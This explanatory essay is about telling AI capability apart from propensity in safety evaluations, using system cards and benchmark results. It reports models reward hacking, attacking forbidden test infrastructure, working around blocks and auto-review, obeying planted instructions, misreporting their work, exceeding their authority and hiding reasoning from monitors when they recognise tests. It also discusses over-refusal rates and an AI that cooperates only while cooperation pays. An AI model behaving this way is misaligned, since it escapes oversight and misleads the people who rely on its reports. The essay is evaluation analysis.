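| From benchmarks used in training | +0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |
| From a benchmark left out of training | +0.0190 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |

The gain of 0.019 means the predictor correctly orders about 19 more of every 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. That is useful if it takes few resources, but it would rarely change a decision about an individual question. The gain on familiar benchmarks is close to zero.

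A p-value of 0.0068 means that gains this consistent would be rare if the added information made no difference. It doesn't measure the size of the gain, and it probably overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats the twelve models as independent even though they come from four families and all answered the same questions. There were also only six benchmarks to leave out, so an unusual result on one or two could account for much of the average.

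The predictor received descriptions of the questions, not the models' measured tendencies, so the result doesn't show that a model's measured caution on one test can predict its conduct on another. The bands may have helped partly because they captured some other feature of the questions, such as whether a question involves uncertainty. Shuffling the bands between questions would show how much of the gain depends on their content.

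One comparison does support using bands. When the researchers replaced each band with its midpoint, AUROC on unseen benchmarks fell by 0.007 to 0.008, depending on how they rounded, although one of the three differences could easily be due to chance. A band can distinguish a question that requires strict neutrality from one where the tendency is irrelevant, but the midpoint is zero for both.

The small gain doesn't mean that tendencies matter little for safety, because a question from a law school test leaves little room for extraversion or risk aversion to affect the answer. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more in long tasks, in social settings and for agents. That is plausible given how much the choices in PropensityBench varied, but this experiment didn't test it.

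### A larger set of tendencies

Four tendencies, one of them a preference between colours, are too few to describe a model's character. In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released rubrics and questions for 28 tendencies, with 8,376 items in total. The collection covers attitudes to risk and delay, needs such as affiliation and power, personality traits, ways of influencing others, and values such as security and tradition. Several are relevant to safety, including Machiavellianism, altruism and the need for power. The collection has no separate scale for lying or sycophancy, so it can't replace tests such as MASK.

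Its main contribution is a common scale. Researchers in different laboratories who measure the need for power with the same rubric and items can compare their results directly. They can also use the rubrics to label questions in existing benchmarks, which would show where a supposed ability test also depends on a tendency.

No item is meant to penalise both too little and too much of a tendency, although the two-sided model allows this. Each item separates two neighbouring levels, and its intended band runs from the less extreme level to the opposite end of the scale, such as −2 to +3. Researchers can still locate an AI model on the scale by combining items that test opposite ends, but they would need other items to test whether success has the hill shape that the formula predicts.

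The labels are also least reliable near neutral. GPT-4o wrote the items, and GPT-5.1 then judged their bands without seeing the intended ones. Its judgment matched the intended band exactly for 59.7% of items with a band of −2 to +3, but for only 8.8% of items with a band of −3 to 0 and 7.7% with a band of 0 to +3. Testers may therefore find it easier to detect a strong tendency than to tell a neutral model from a slightly biased one.

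Agreement between a generator and an annotator shows only that the items fit their rubrics fairly well. Both are OpenAI models and may share misconceptions about, say, narcissism. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independently correct bands to compare with, and their check didn't measure the tendencies of any AI system. A stronger test would be to measure several models' need for power with the battery and check whether higher-scoring models more often choose the harmful tool when a PropensityBench scenario offers them power.

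## Testing whether more capable models behave better

The claim that greater capability should not fix a propensity could mean that making a model more capable doesn't repair a bad tendency, or that a model's capability doesn't determine which tendencies it has. Either could be true while the other is false. If training for users' approval turned every very capable model into a flatterer, because such models are best at guessing what users want to hear, capability would determine the tendency without repairing anything. If all but a few models became more honest as they became more capable, capability would often repair dishonesty but wouldn't determine whether a given model was honest.

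To find out whether greater capability corrects a bad tendency, researchers have to make a badly behaved model more capable without training it against the behaviour, then retest it. The 2024 sycophancy results come close to this, since sycophancy rose with capability even among base models. Finding equally capable models that behave differently, or one model that behaves differently when only its instructions change, is enough to show that capability doesn't determine a tendency.

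OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which one model's behaviour changed but its capability did not. OpenAI gave models office tasks in email, messaging and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, caused an unintended outcome such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase in 18.8% of runs. When OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. However, the policy also specified which actions needed approval, so some of the fall may reflect better information.

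Models from different companies also vary widely in how often they reward hack, which means exploiting a gap in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured this across 25 scenarios. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. These models aren't equally capable, and a model that can't complete a task honestly can score well only by cheating, so differences in ability may explain part of the gap.

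### Intelligence and good conduct

A model that misunderstands what people allow will sometimes break their rules by accident. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also covered monitoring notifications. A model that understood the user better would probably have left the alerts on. Better understanding may also help during training, since a more capable model should be more likely to learn the intended rule from a developer's examples instead of a crude approximation.

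A model can understand a rule without being inclined to follow it. Ren and colleagues distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's distress, from compassionate empathy, which includes wanting to relieve it. A swindler can use cognitive empathy to deceive people. Ren and colleagues also mention goal misgeneralisation, in which a model's abilities carry over to new situations but the goal its developer meant to teach does not. A more capable model would then pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

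More capable models also tend to follow instructions better, so perhaps developers can simply tell them how to behave. Ren and colleagues describe this argument for social bias, where a model that understands racism well would need only an instruction to avoid it. The effect of the approval policy on GPT-5.6 Sol gives the argument some support. But people can also instruct a model to do harm, as with the system prompts that encouraged Grok 4.20 to assist misuse. And a model that could follow an instruction to avoid bias may not avoid it without one. In 2024, general capability correlated at only 33.2% with scores on Discrim-Eval, which compares decisions such as loan approvals across social groups.

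A more ambitious argument is that a capable model would see how much it gains from cooperating with people. Ren and colleagues outline it without endorsing it: AI systems will face deception and aggression just as people do, and stable alliances with people would help them deal with both. Game theory makes the argument more precise. Suppose two parties meet repeatedly and each earns $R$ per round while both cooperate. Either can earn $T$ once by cheating, after which both earn only $P$ per round. If the chance of another round is always $\delta$, steady cooperation pays when

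$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With $T = 5$, $R = 3$ and $P = 1$, a model that plans ahead will cooperate if the probability of another round is above 0.5, while one that considers only the current round will cheat.

The same foresight lets the model recognise when cooperation no longer benefits it. If it becomes powerful enough to earn 2.9 per round without its partner's help, the threshold rises to 2/2.1, or about 0.95. If it expects nobody to notice its cheating, it has nothing to lose by cheating. A model that cooperates only because of this calculation will stop when circumstances no longer favour cooperation, whereas a model that cared about the other party would still have a reason to continue.

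Greater capability also gives a model more ways to pursue a bad aim. OpenAI tested models on the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges in which a model must capture a hidden "flag" to prove it has broken into a system. OpenAI placed a second flag in the test infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. Reaching that flag took about as much skill as one of the easier challenges, so a weak model couldn't have cheated even if it tried. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4% of runs.

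GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden systems. Almost none of this improvement came from Astra being capable enough to succeed without cheating, because it captured the assigned flag in only 1.3% of runs. In the other runs, it failed at its task and still left the second flag alone. That suggests a change in tendency, unless Astra recognised the trap.

### Trends across model generations

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* predicted that sycophancy would begin to improve with scale, as TruthfulQA scores had. The comparison is weak because learning more facts helps a model on TruthfulQA, whereas a model that flatters a user may already know the right answer. A more capable model might still be less sycophantic because it notices that the user would prefer a correct answer to agreement.

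Desai and colleagues found that sycophancy still got worse as capability rose in a sample that included newer models, which counts against the prediction so far. But the sample had few of the most capable models, so the prediction could still hold for those.

OpenAI has published more detailed comparisons for deception and for exceeding authorised scope (doing things the user or developer hasn't permitted). The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

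| Test | What counts as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Trying to get around a second model that has blocked a risky command | 5% | 0% |
| Respecting warnings | Working around a barrier such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
| ExploitGym second flag | Attacking the forbidden systems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following planted instructions, for example to disclose private information | 52% | 0% |
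| Office tasks, without the policy | Causing an unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Astra was also more honest about its work. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, such as claiming checks that were never made, Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as Astra. When OpenAI set a task that needed a web search but made the search tool unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

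OpenAI built the auto-review and warning tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have trained on them. But OpenAI designed many of the tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, and the next two in the series didn't follow the pattern.

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

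Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. This suggests that capability training could make conduct worse, since rewarding a model for persistence may also reward it for ignoring barriers it should respect. But OpenAI still had to investigate the cause, and the press reports give no rates, so it is unclear how much the model's conduct worsened.

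OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Across these four models, behavior improved sharply, worsened, and ended close to its earlier level, even though OpenAI was making the models more capable.

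The shelved model also points to a selection effect. If developers withhold capable models that behave badly, outside researchers will rarely test them. A correlation calculated only from released models will then make the relationship between capability and good behaviour look more positive than it is.

### Tying a tendency to capability through training

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose the model earns 1 point whenever the grader accepts its result. It can try the task honestly, with a 30% chance of success, or fake the result, which fools the grader 80% of the time. Faking earns 0.8 points on average and trying honestly earns 0.3, so training makes the model more likely to fake results.

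Now suppose the grader deducts 3 points whenever it catches a fake. The average reward for faking becomes

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2,$$

which is less than honesty earns. Training now favours honesty, and any gain in honest skill strengthens the incentive. Good conduct has become tied to capability.

A more capable model can behave worse if it improves faster than the grader. It might succeed honestly 70% of the time but fool the grader 95% of the time. With a penalty of 3 for being caught, faking would then earn $0.95 - 0.05 \times 3 = 0.8$, more than the 0.7 from honest work, under the same rules by which the weaker model learned to be honest.

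OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training. It also had Astra work through many examples to learn how to apply OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. This too could make behaviour depend on capability, since a model that understands the examples better may apply the rules better in new situations.

Ren and colleagues describe this kind of tie as the ideal, because ordinary progress in capability then improves safety too, and companies will spend heavily on capability anyway. They also worry that little computing power may be left for safety if AI systems begin to automate AI research, which makes methods that need no separate effort more valuable.

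A high correlation may therefore come from a successful training recipe, or from a test that measures ability instead of conduct. To tell these apart, a researcher can train small, medium and large models with an old recipe and a new one, and give them all the same test. These invented safety scores show three possible results:

| Explanation | Old recipe: small, medium, large | New recipe: small, medium, large |
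|---|---|---|
| The test measures ability | 40, 60, 80 | 41, 61, 81 |
| The new recipe ties conduct to capability | 40, 41, 40 | 50, 65, 80 |
| The new recipe helps every size equally | 40, 41, 40 | 70, 71, 70 |

Testing only models trained with the new recipe wouldn't distinguish the top two rows, because safety rises with size in both. Testing models trained with the old recipe as well would distinguish them. If the new recipe helps every size equally, capability and safety are unrelated within each recipe, but comparing a small old model with a large new one would still make them look related.

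OpenAI's office tasks provide part of this comparison. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, Luna, Terra and Sol. Their scores on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians, roughly rank them by capability.

| Model | HealthBench Professional | Unintended outcomes | With approval policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 13.5% | 5.7% |
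| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Within the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable model behaved about as badly as the least capable one. The rank correlation between capability and safety is +0.5 without the policy and −0.5 with it, so three models are too few to determine even its sign. The fall from Sol to Astra is much larger than any difference within the family. The change of recipe is therefore a more likely explanation than capability, but Astra differs from Sol in both.

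OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 models could help separate the effects of capability and training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* claims that training these models with methods similar to Astra's gave them the same advances in alignment. If GPT-6 Luna caused far fewer unintended outcomes than an equally capable GPT-5.6 model, the improvement would be due to the training recipe. Comparing GPT-6 Luna, Sol and Astra would then show whether the recipe makes behavior depend on capability or helps models of all sizes equally.

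### Evaluation awareness

A capable model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. More recently, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

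A rough calculation shows how much awareness would be needed to explain Astra's better results. Suppose Sol never recognised the warning test, while Astra behaved perfectly when it recognised the test and exactly like Sol when it didn't. To bring the failure rate down from 64% to 19%, Astra would have to recognise the test in

$$1 - \frac{19}{64} \approx 70\%$$

of runs. That is well above 20.6%, but it isn't impossible, because researchers who look for awareness in a model's written reasoning will miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

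Awareness of being tested can make a model look less safe than it is in real use. OpenAI studied metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Models that did this often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model that believed it was being graded on persistence might ignore a warning that it would otherwise respect. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

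OpenAI's finding suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can exaggerate bad behaviour as well as hide it. This complicates thezvi's reading of the GPT-6.2 results, which is that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground because tests become more misleading as models improve. That reading would be right if awareness mainly hid bad behaviour.

OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with Sol. The flags came from examining the models' written reasoning, but OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the drop could therefore be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect. This problem affects the ExploitGym result less, because an attack on a forbidden system is an action that can be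 observed without relying on the model's written reasoning.

OpenAI makes tests harder for models to recognise by having different models continue the same real conversations, with identifying details removed. When it tests agents, another language model simulates the replies from their tools. A capable model can still notice inconsistencies in those replies, so OpenAI says it needs to keep checking the simulated results against what models do in live use.

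## Checking a developer's claim that a model is safer

Developers usually publish a safety score together with a claim about what it means. A reader can check the claim by asking five questions:

1. Which group does the property belong to: prerequisite capability, propensity, dangerous capability or a mixture?
2. Which way is the score oriented?
3. How does the score relate to general capability, and across which models?
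4. Could inability or refusal explain the result?
5. What does the claim add to the number?

The fifth question matters because a developer can report an accurate figure and still claim too much. For example, a developer might find that its model declined 97% of 500 test requests and conclude that the model is safe for schools. That conclusion also depends on assumptions about what pupils will ask, how their conversations will develop, and how bad the other 3% of responses are.

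### BBQ and its two halves

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Each item has a short story, a question and three possible answers, one of which is that there isn't enough information to tell. For example, an item might describe a teenager and a pensioner waiting at a bank's help desk and ask which of them can't use the bank's app. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The disambiguated version adds that the teenager couldn't log in, so the right answer is the teenager.

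The ambiguous questions mainly test the propensity to fall back on a stereotype when information is missing, while the disambiguated questions mainly test reading, a prerequisite capability. Stereotypes can also interfere with reading, so a model that does worse when the stated fact contradicts the stereotype is showing bias, but you can't see this from its overall accuracy.

Higher accuracy is better on both halves. BBQ also has a bias score, for which zero is best. On the ambiguous questions it is

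$$\text{bias} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times (2s - 1),$$

where $s$ is the share of the model's wrong answers that match the stereotype. Suppose two models each get 20% of the ambiguous questions wrong. If half of the first model's errors match the stereotype, its bias score is 0. If 90% of the second model's errors do, its score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A negative score means that the errors mostly go against the stereotype, so a lower score isn't always better.

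Ren and colleagues report that accuracy on the disambiguated half correlated 76.8% with general capability, nearly as high as for MT-Bench. A developer can therefore expect a better score on that half just by building a more capable model. The correlation for the ambiguous half was −37.3%, but with only about 26 models, this is weak evidence that more capable models rely more on stereotypes.

A model that always answered "can't tell" would score 100% on the ambiguous half and 0% on the disambiguated half, so developers should publish a separate score for each. If a new model's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% on the ambiguous questions and rises from 60% to 92% on the disambiguated ones, its average rises from 70% to 82%. The developer could advertise a 12-point improvement on a bias test, even though the model now guesses more often when it has no basis for an answer.

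### Refusals in a system card

A system card is the report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has results for harmful and harmless requests in the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested the model without those safeguards, first through the API, which gives software developers direct access, and then with the system prompt used on its consumer site, claude.ai.

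| Model | Harmless responses, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |

The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests where the model's response didn't facilitate the harm, so higher is safer. For over-refusal, lower is better. Both scores depend on how well the model recognizes harmful requests and how willing it is to refuse.

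The small differences in the table are easier to judge as failure rates. On the API, graders counted Fable 5.1's responses as harmful for 5.33% of the harmful requests, compared with 3.66% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1's rate is nearly 50% higher, and the gap is larger than the two margins of error combined. With the claude.ai prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lower rate, at 0.47% compared with 1.46% for Opus 5. A developer could therefore make Fable 5.1 look either safer or less safe than Opus 5 by choosing which pair of figures to publish.

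The card gives no correlation with general capability, and the table has too few models to calculate a useful one. Fable 5.1 outperforms Fable 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests but has a lower harmless response rate on the API, so greater capability didn't guarantee a better result here.

Sonnet 5's harmless response rate may have been slightly higher because it was less able to give harmful answers, since Anthropic describes its Opus and Mythos models as more capable. But Anthropic's reading of the responses points to a different explanation for the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. It had evidently recognised the danger, so the problem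 was that it went on to give related detail anyway.

Whether this made the model less safe depends partly on one's view of harm reduction. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict and that many of the responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use. A reader who thinks drug users should get advice on safer injection might count some of those responses as successes.

A change in willingness to refuse could also explain some of the API result, because Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 5 as well. It explains the claude.ai result less easily, because there Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on both harmful and harmless requests. The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures on harmful requests to less than a tenth of the API rate, but also made it refuse about one harmless request in 300. The prompt didn't change the model, so a software developer who uses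 the API without such a prompt shouldn't rely on the claude.ai figures.

Some differences between the models may also come from their settings. Fable 5.1 is available only with "thinking", meaning that it reasons at length before it answers. For models that users can run with or without thinking, Anthropic combines the results from both settings.

Tests that use single requests can also make a model look safer than it is. On child safety, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests through the API, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% (±6 points) of longer conversations. In some of those conversations, it accepted an academic or protective reason for a request and gave specific details about grooming tactics. The two tests use different grading rules, so the 16-point gap doesn't precisely measure how much worse the model does in longer conversations.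 According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November paper that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

These figures support the claims that Fable 5.1 rarely over-refuses and that the claude.ai prompt greatly reduces harmful responses. They don't support a claim that Fable 5.1 is safer than its predecessors in general, and Anthropic doesn't make one. Anthropic calls the results mixed and publishes the figures on which its newest model came last.

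### Sorting the rest of the card

The same card covers many other properties, which belong to different groups.

| Property | Group | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure | Propensity | Less honest than recent Claude models |
| Answering factual questions from memory | Mixture of knowledge and guessing | More right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5, fewer abstentions |
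| Resisting planted instructions | Mixture | Anthropic's best result on one external benchmark |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Dangerous capability | At least as able as Mythos 5 |
| Helping to make known chemical or biological weapons | Dangerous capability | Could meaningfully help someone with basic training |
| Completing hidden side tasks undetected | Dangerous capability | Among the most able models Anthropic has tested |

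None of these results separately measures whether the model recognizes harm. Anthropic could measure this by asking the model whether each request in its refusal tests is harmful.

Anthropic separates ability from willingness well in its test of influence campaigns, in which a model plans and runs a simulated covert operation. It used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safeguards, so refusals couldn't hide what the model could do. The score fell in the range Anthropic associates with harmful ability, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to show differences between strong models and the people being influenced were simulated. A claim that the model could influence real people would therefore go beyond what the test measured.

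### Comparing an announcement with the evidence

Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model achieved the best scores to date on an automated behavioural audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. It also describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. These claims are about propensities, so a test of behaviour is the right kind of evidence for them.

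Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without production safeguards. Of the models compared, it helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and refused malicious requests least often. By contrast, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate requests. In both cases, a different threshold for refusing could explain the results without any change in how well the model recognises malice.

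The announcement also mentions that outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) studied whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and states that its summary doesn't assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. The summary therefore isn't outside support for the announcement's claims about the model's behaviour. METR also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

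### Tests built from an older model's failures

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessors on harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. If the figures are right, a change in the refusal threshold alone wouldn't explain both improvements.

But some of OpenAI's comparisons give the newer model an advantage. One uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from automated attackers that OpenAI had instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If the testers keep only the 100 prompts that defeated the old model, the new one will fail on about 10 of them and look ten times safer. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion would usually be smaller. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected the earlier models to score lower for this reason. Half of the prompts came from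 an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training. This helps to show that Astra didn't just learn the training attacks, but it doesn't remove the advantage.

Its test with adaptive attackers is fairer because they adjust their attack to each model. Astra improved on that test too, so the claim of greater resistance doesn't depend on the fixed prompts alone. A model passes only if it resists all $n$ attempts. A model that independently resists each attempt with probability 0.99 would resist all of 100 attempts only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time, so a percentage from this test means little without the number of attempts.

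### Common gaps between measurements and claims

Many benchmarks are designed in ways that lead to faults like these. Yu and colleagues chose 210 benchmarks through a broad literature review, using a definition of AI safety that covers any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI. For each benchmark, they coded which risks it tested for, how its results were converted into a measure of risk, and how that measure was connected to real-world harm.

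They found that 170 of the benchmarks, or 81%, tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers had already anticipated, and only two looked for unforeseen behaviour. A narrow test can still be useful if its designers explain its limits, but only 72 benchmarks came with such an explanation.

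Most of the benchmarks also treated all failures as equally serious. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those justified the levels with something like earlier research or an industry standard. Without such levels, a model that gave out one nerve agent recipe could get the same score as a model that made one rude joke. Yu and colleagues also point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the actual harm.

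They suggest weighting test results by how common each kind of request is in real use:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}.$$

If a model refuses 98% of one kind of request, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 messages, it will answer about 2 such requests per million messages. If it refuses 95% of another kind that makes up one in 100 messages, it will answer about 500 per million. The refusal rates differ by only 3 percentage points, but the model will answer about 250 times as many requests of the second kind.

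This correction helps, but it counts every answer as harmful, even a useless one from an incompetent model. It also leaves out severity, so a rare request for help with a biological weapon could have almost no effect on the result. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating severity as well.

### Reporting ability and tendency separately

Anthropic has a framework for complying with rules such as the European Union's code of practice, which covers propensities as well as capabilities. The framework provides for outside evaluators to test a version of a model with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. Comparing the two can help show how much of a result comes from what the model knows and how much from its training to behave well.

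Separate reporting matters because a model's capabilities and propensities can change independently. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, while most of its alignment results stayed close to those of GPT-6 Astra. According to the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI also changed the model's refusal boundaries after finding that it had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capabilities and safeguards in separate sections, which makes such changes easier to follow than a single safety score would.

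In a short example report on an invented model, Heron 2, the developer tests both versions without filters or a system prompt, on the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

| Line | Measure | Heron 1 | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Average on ten ordinary benchmarks | 61% | 70% |
| Prerequisite capability | Harmful requests it identifies as harmful when asked | 80% | 90% |
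| Propensity | Refusals among the harmful requests it identifies | 90% | 90% |
| Mixture | Harmless requests refused | 5% | 3% |
| Propensity | Lies under pressure, on 300 facts that both models know | 30% | 31% |
| Dangerous capability | Expert biology questions answered correctly, using versions without refusal training | 58% | 69% |

If neither model refuses harmful requests that it fails to identify, Heron 1 refuses 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of them and Heron 2 refuses 81%. The separate lines show that the whole gain came from better recognition, but a developer that published only the 72% and 81% figures could claim that Heron 2 had become more determined to avoid harm.

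The developer could truthfully claim that Heron 2 refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones because it is better at telling them apart. The developer should add that it found no change in how often the model refuses requests it recognises as harmful, and no change in honesty, where the one-point difference is well within the margin of error. It should also report that Heron 2 knows more biology that someone could misuse, and describe any new safeguards separately, with their own test results.
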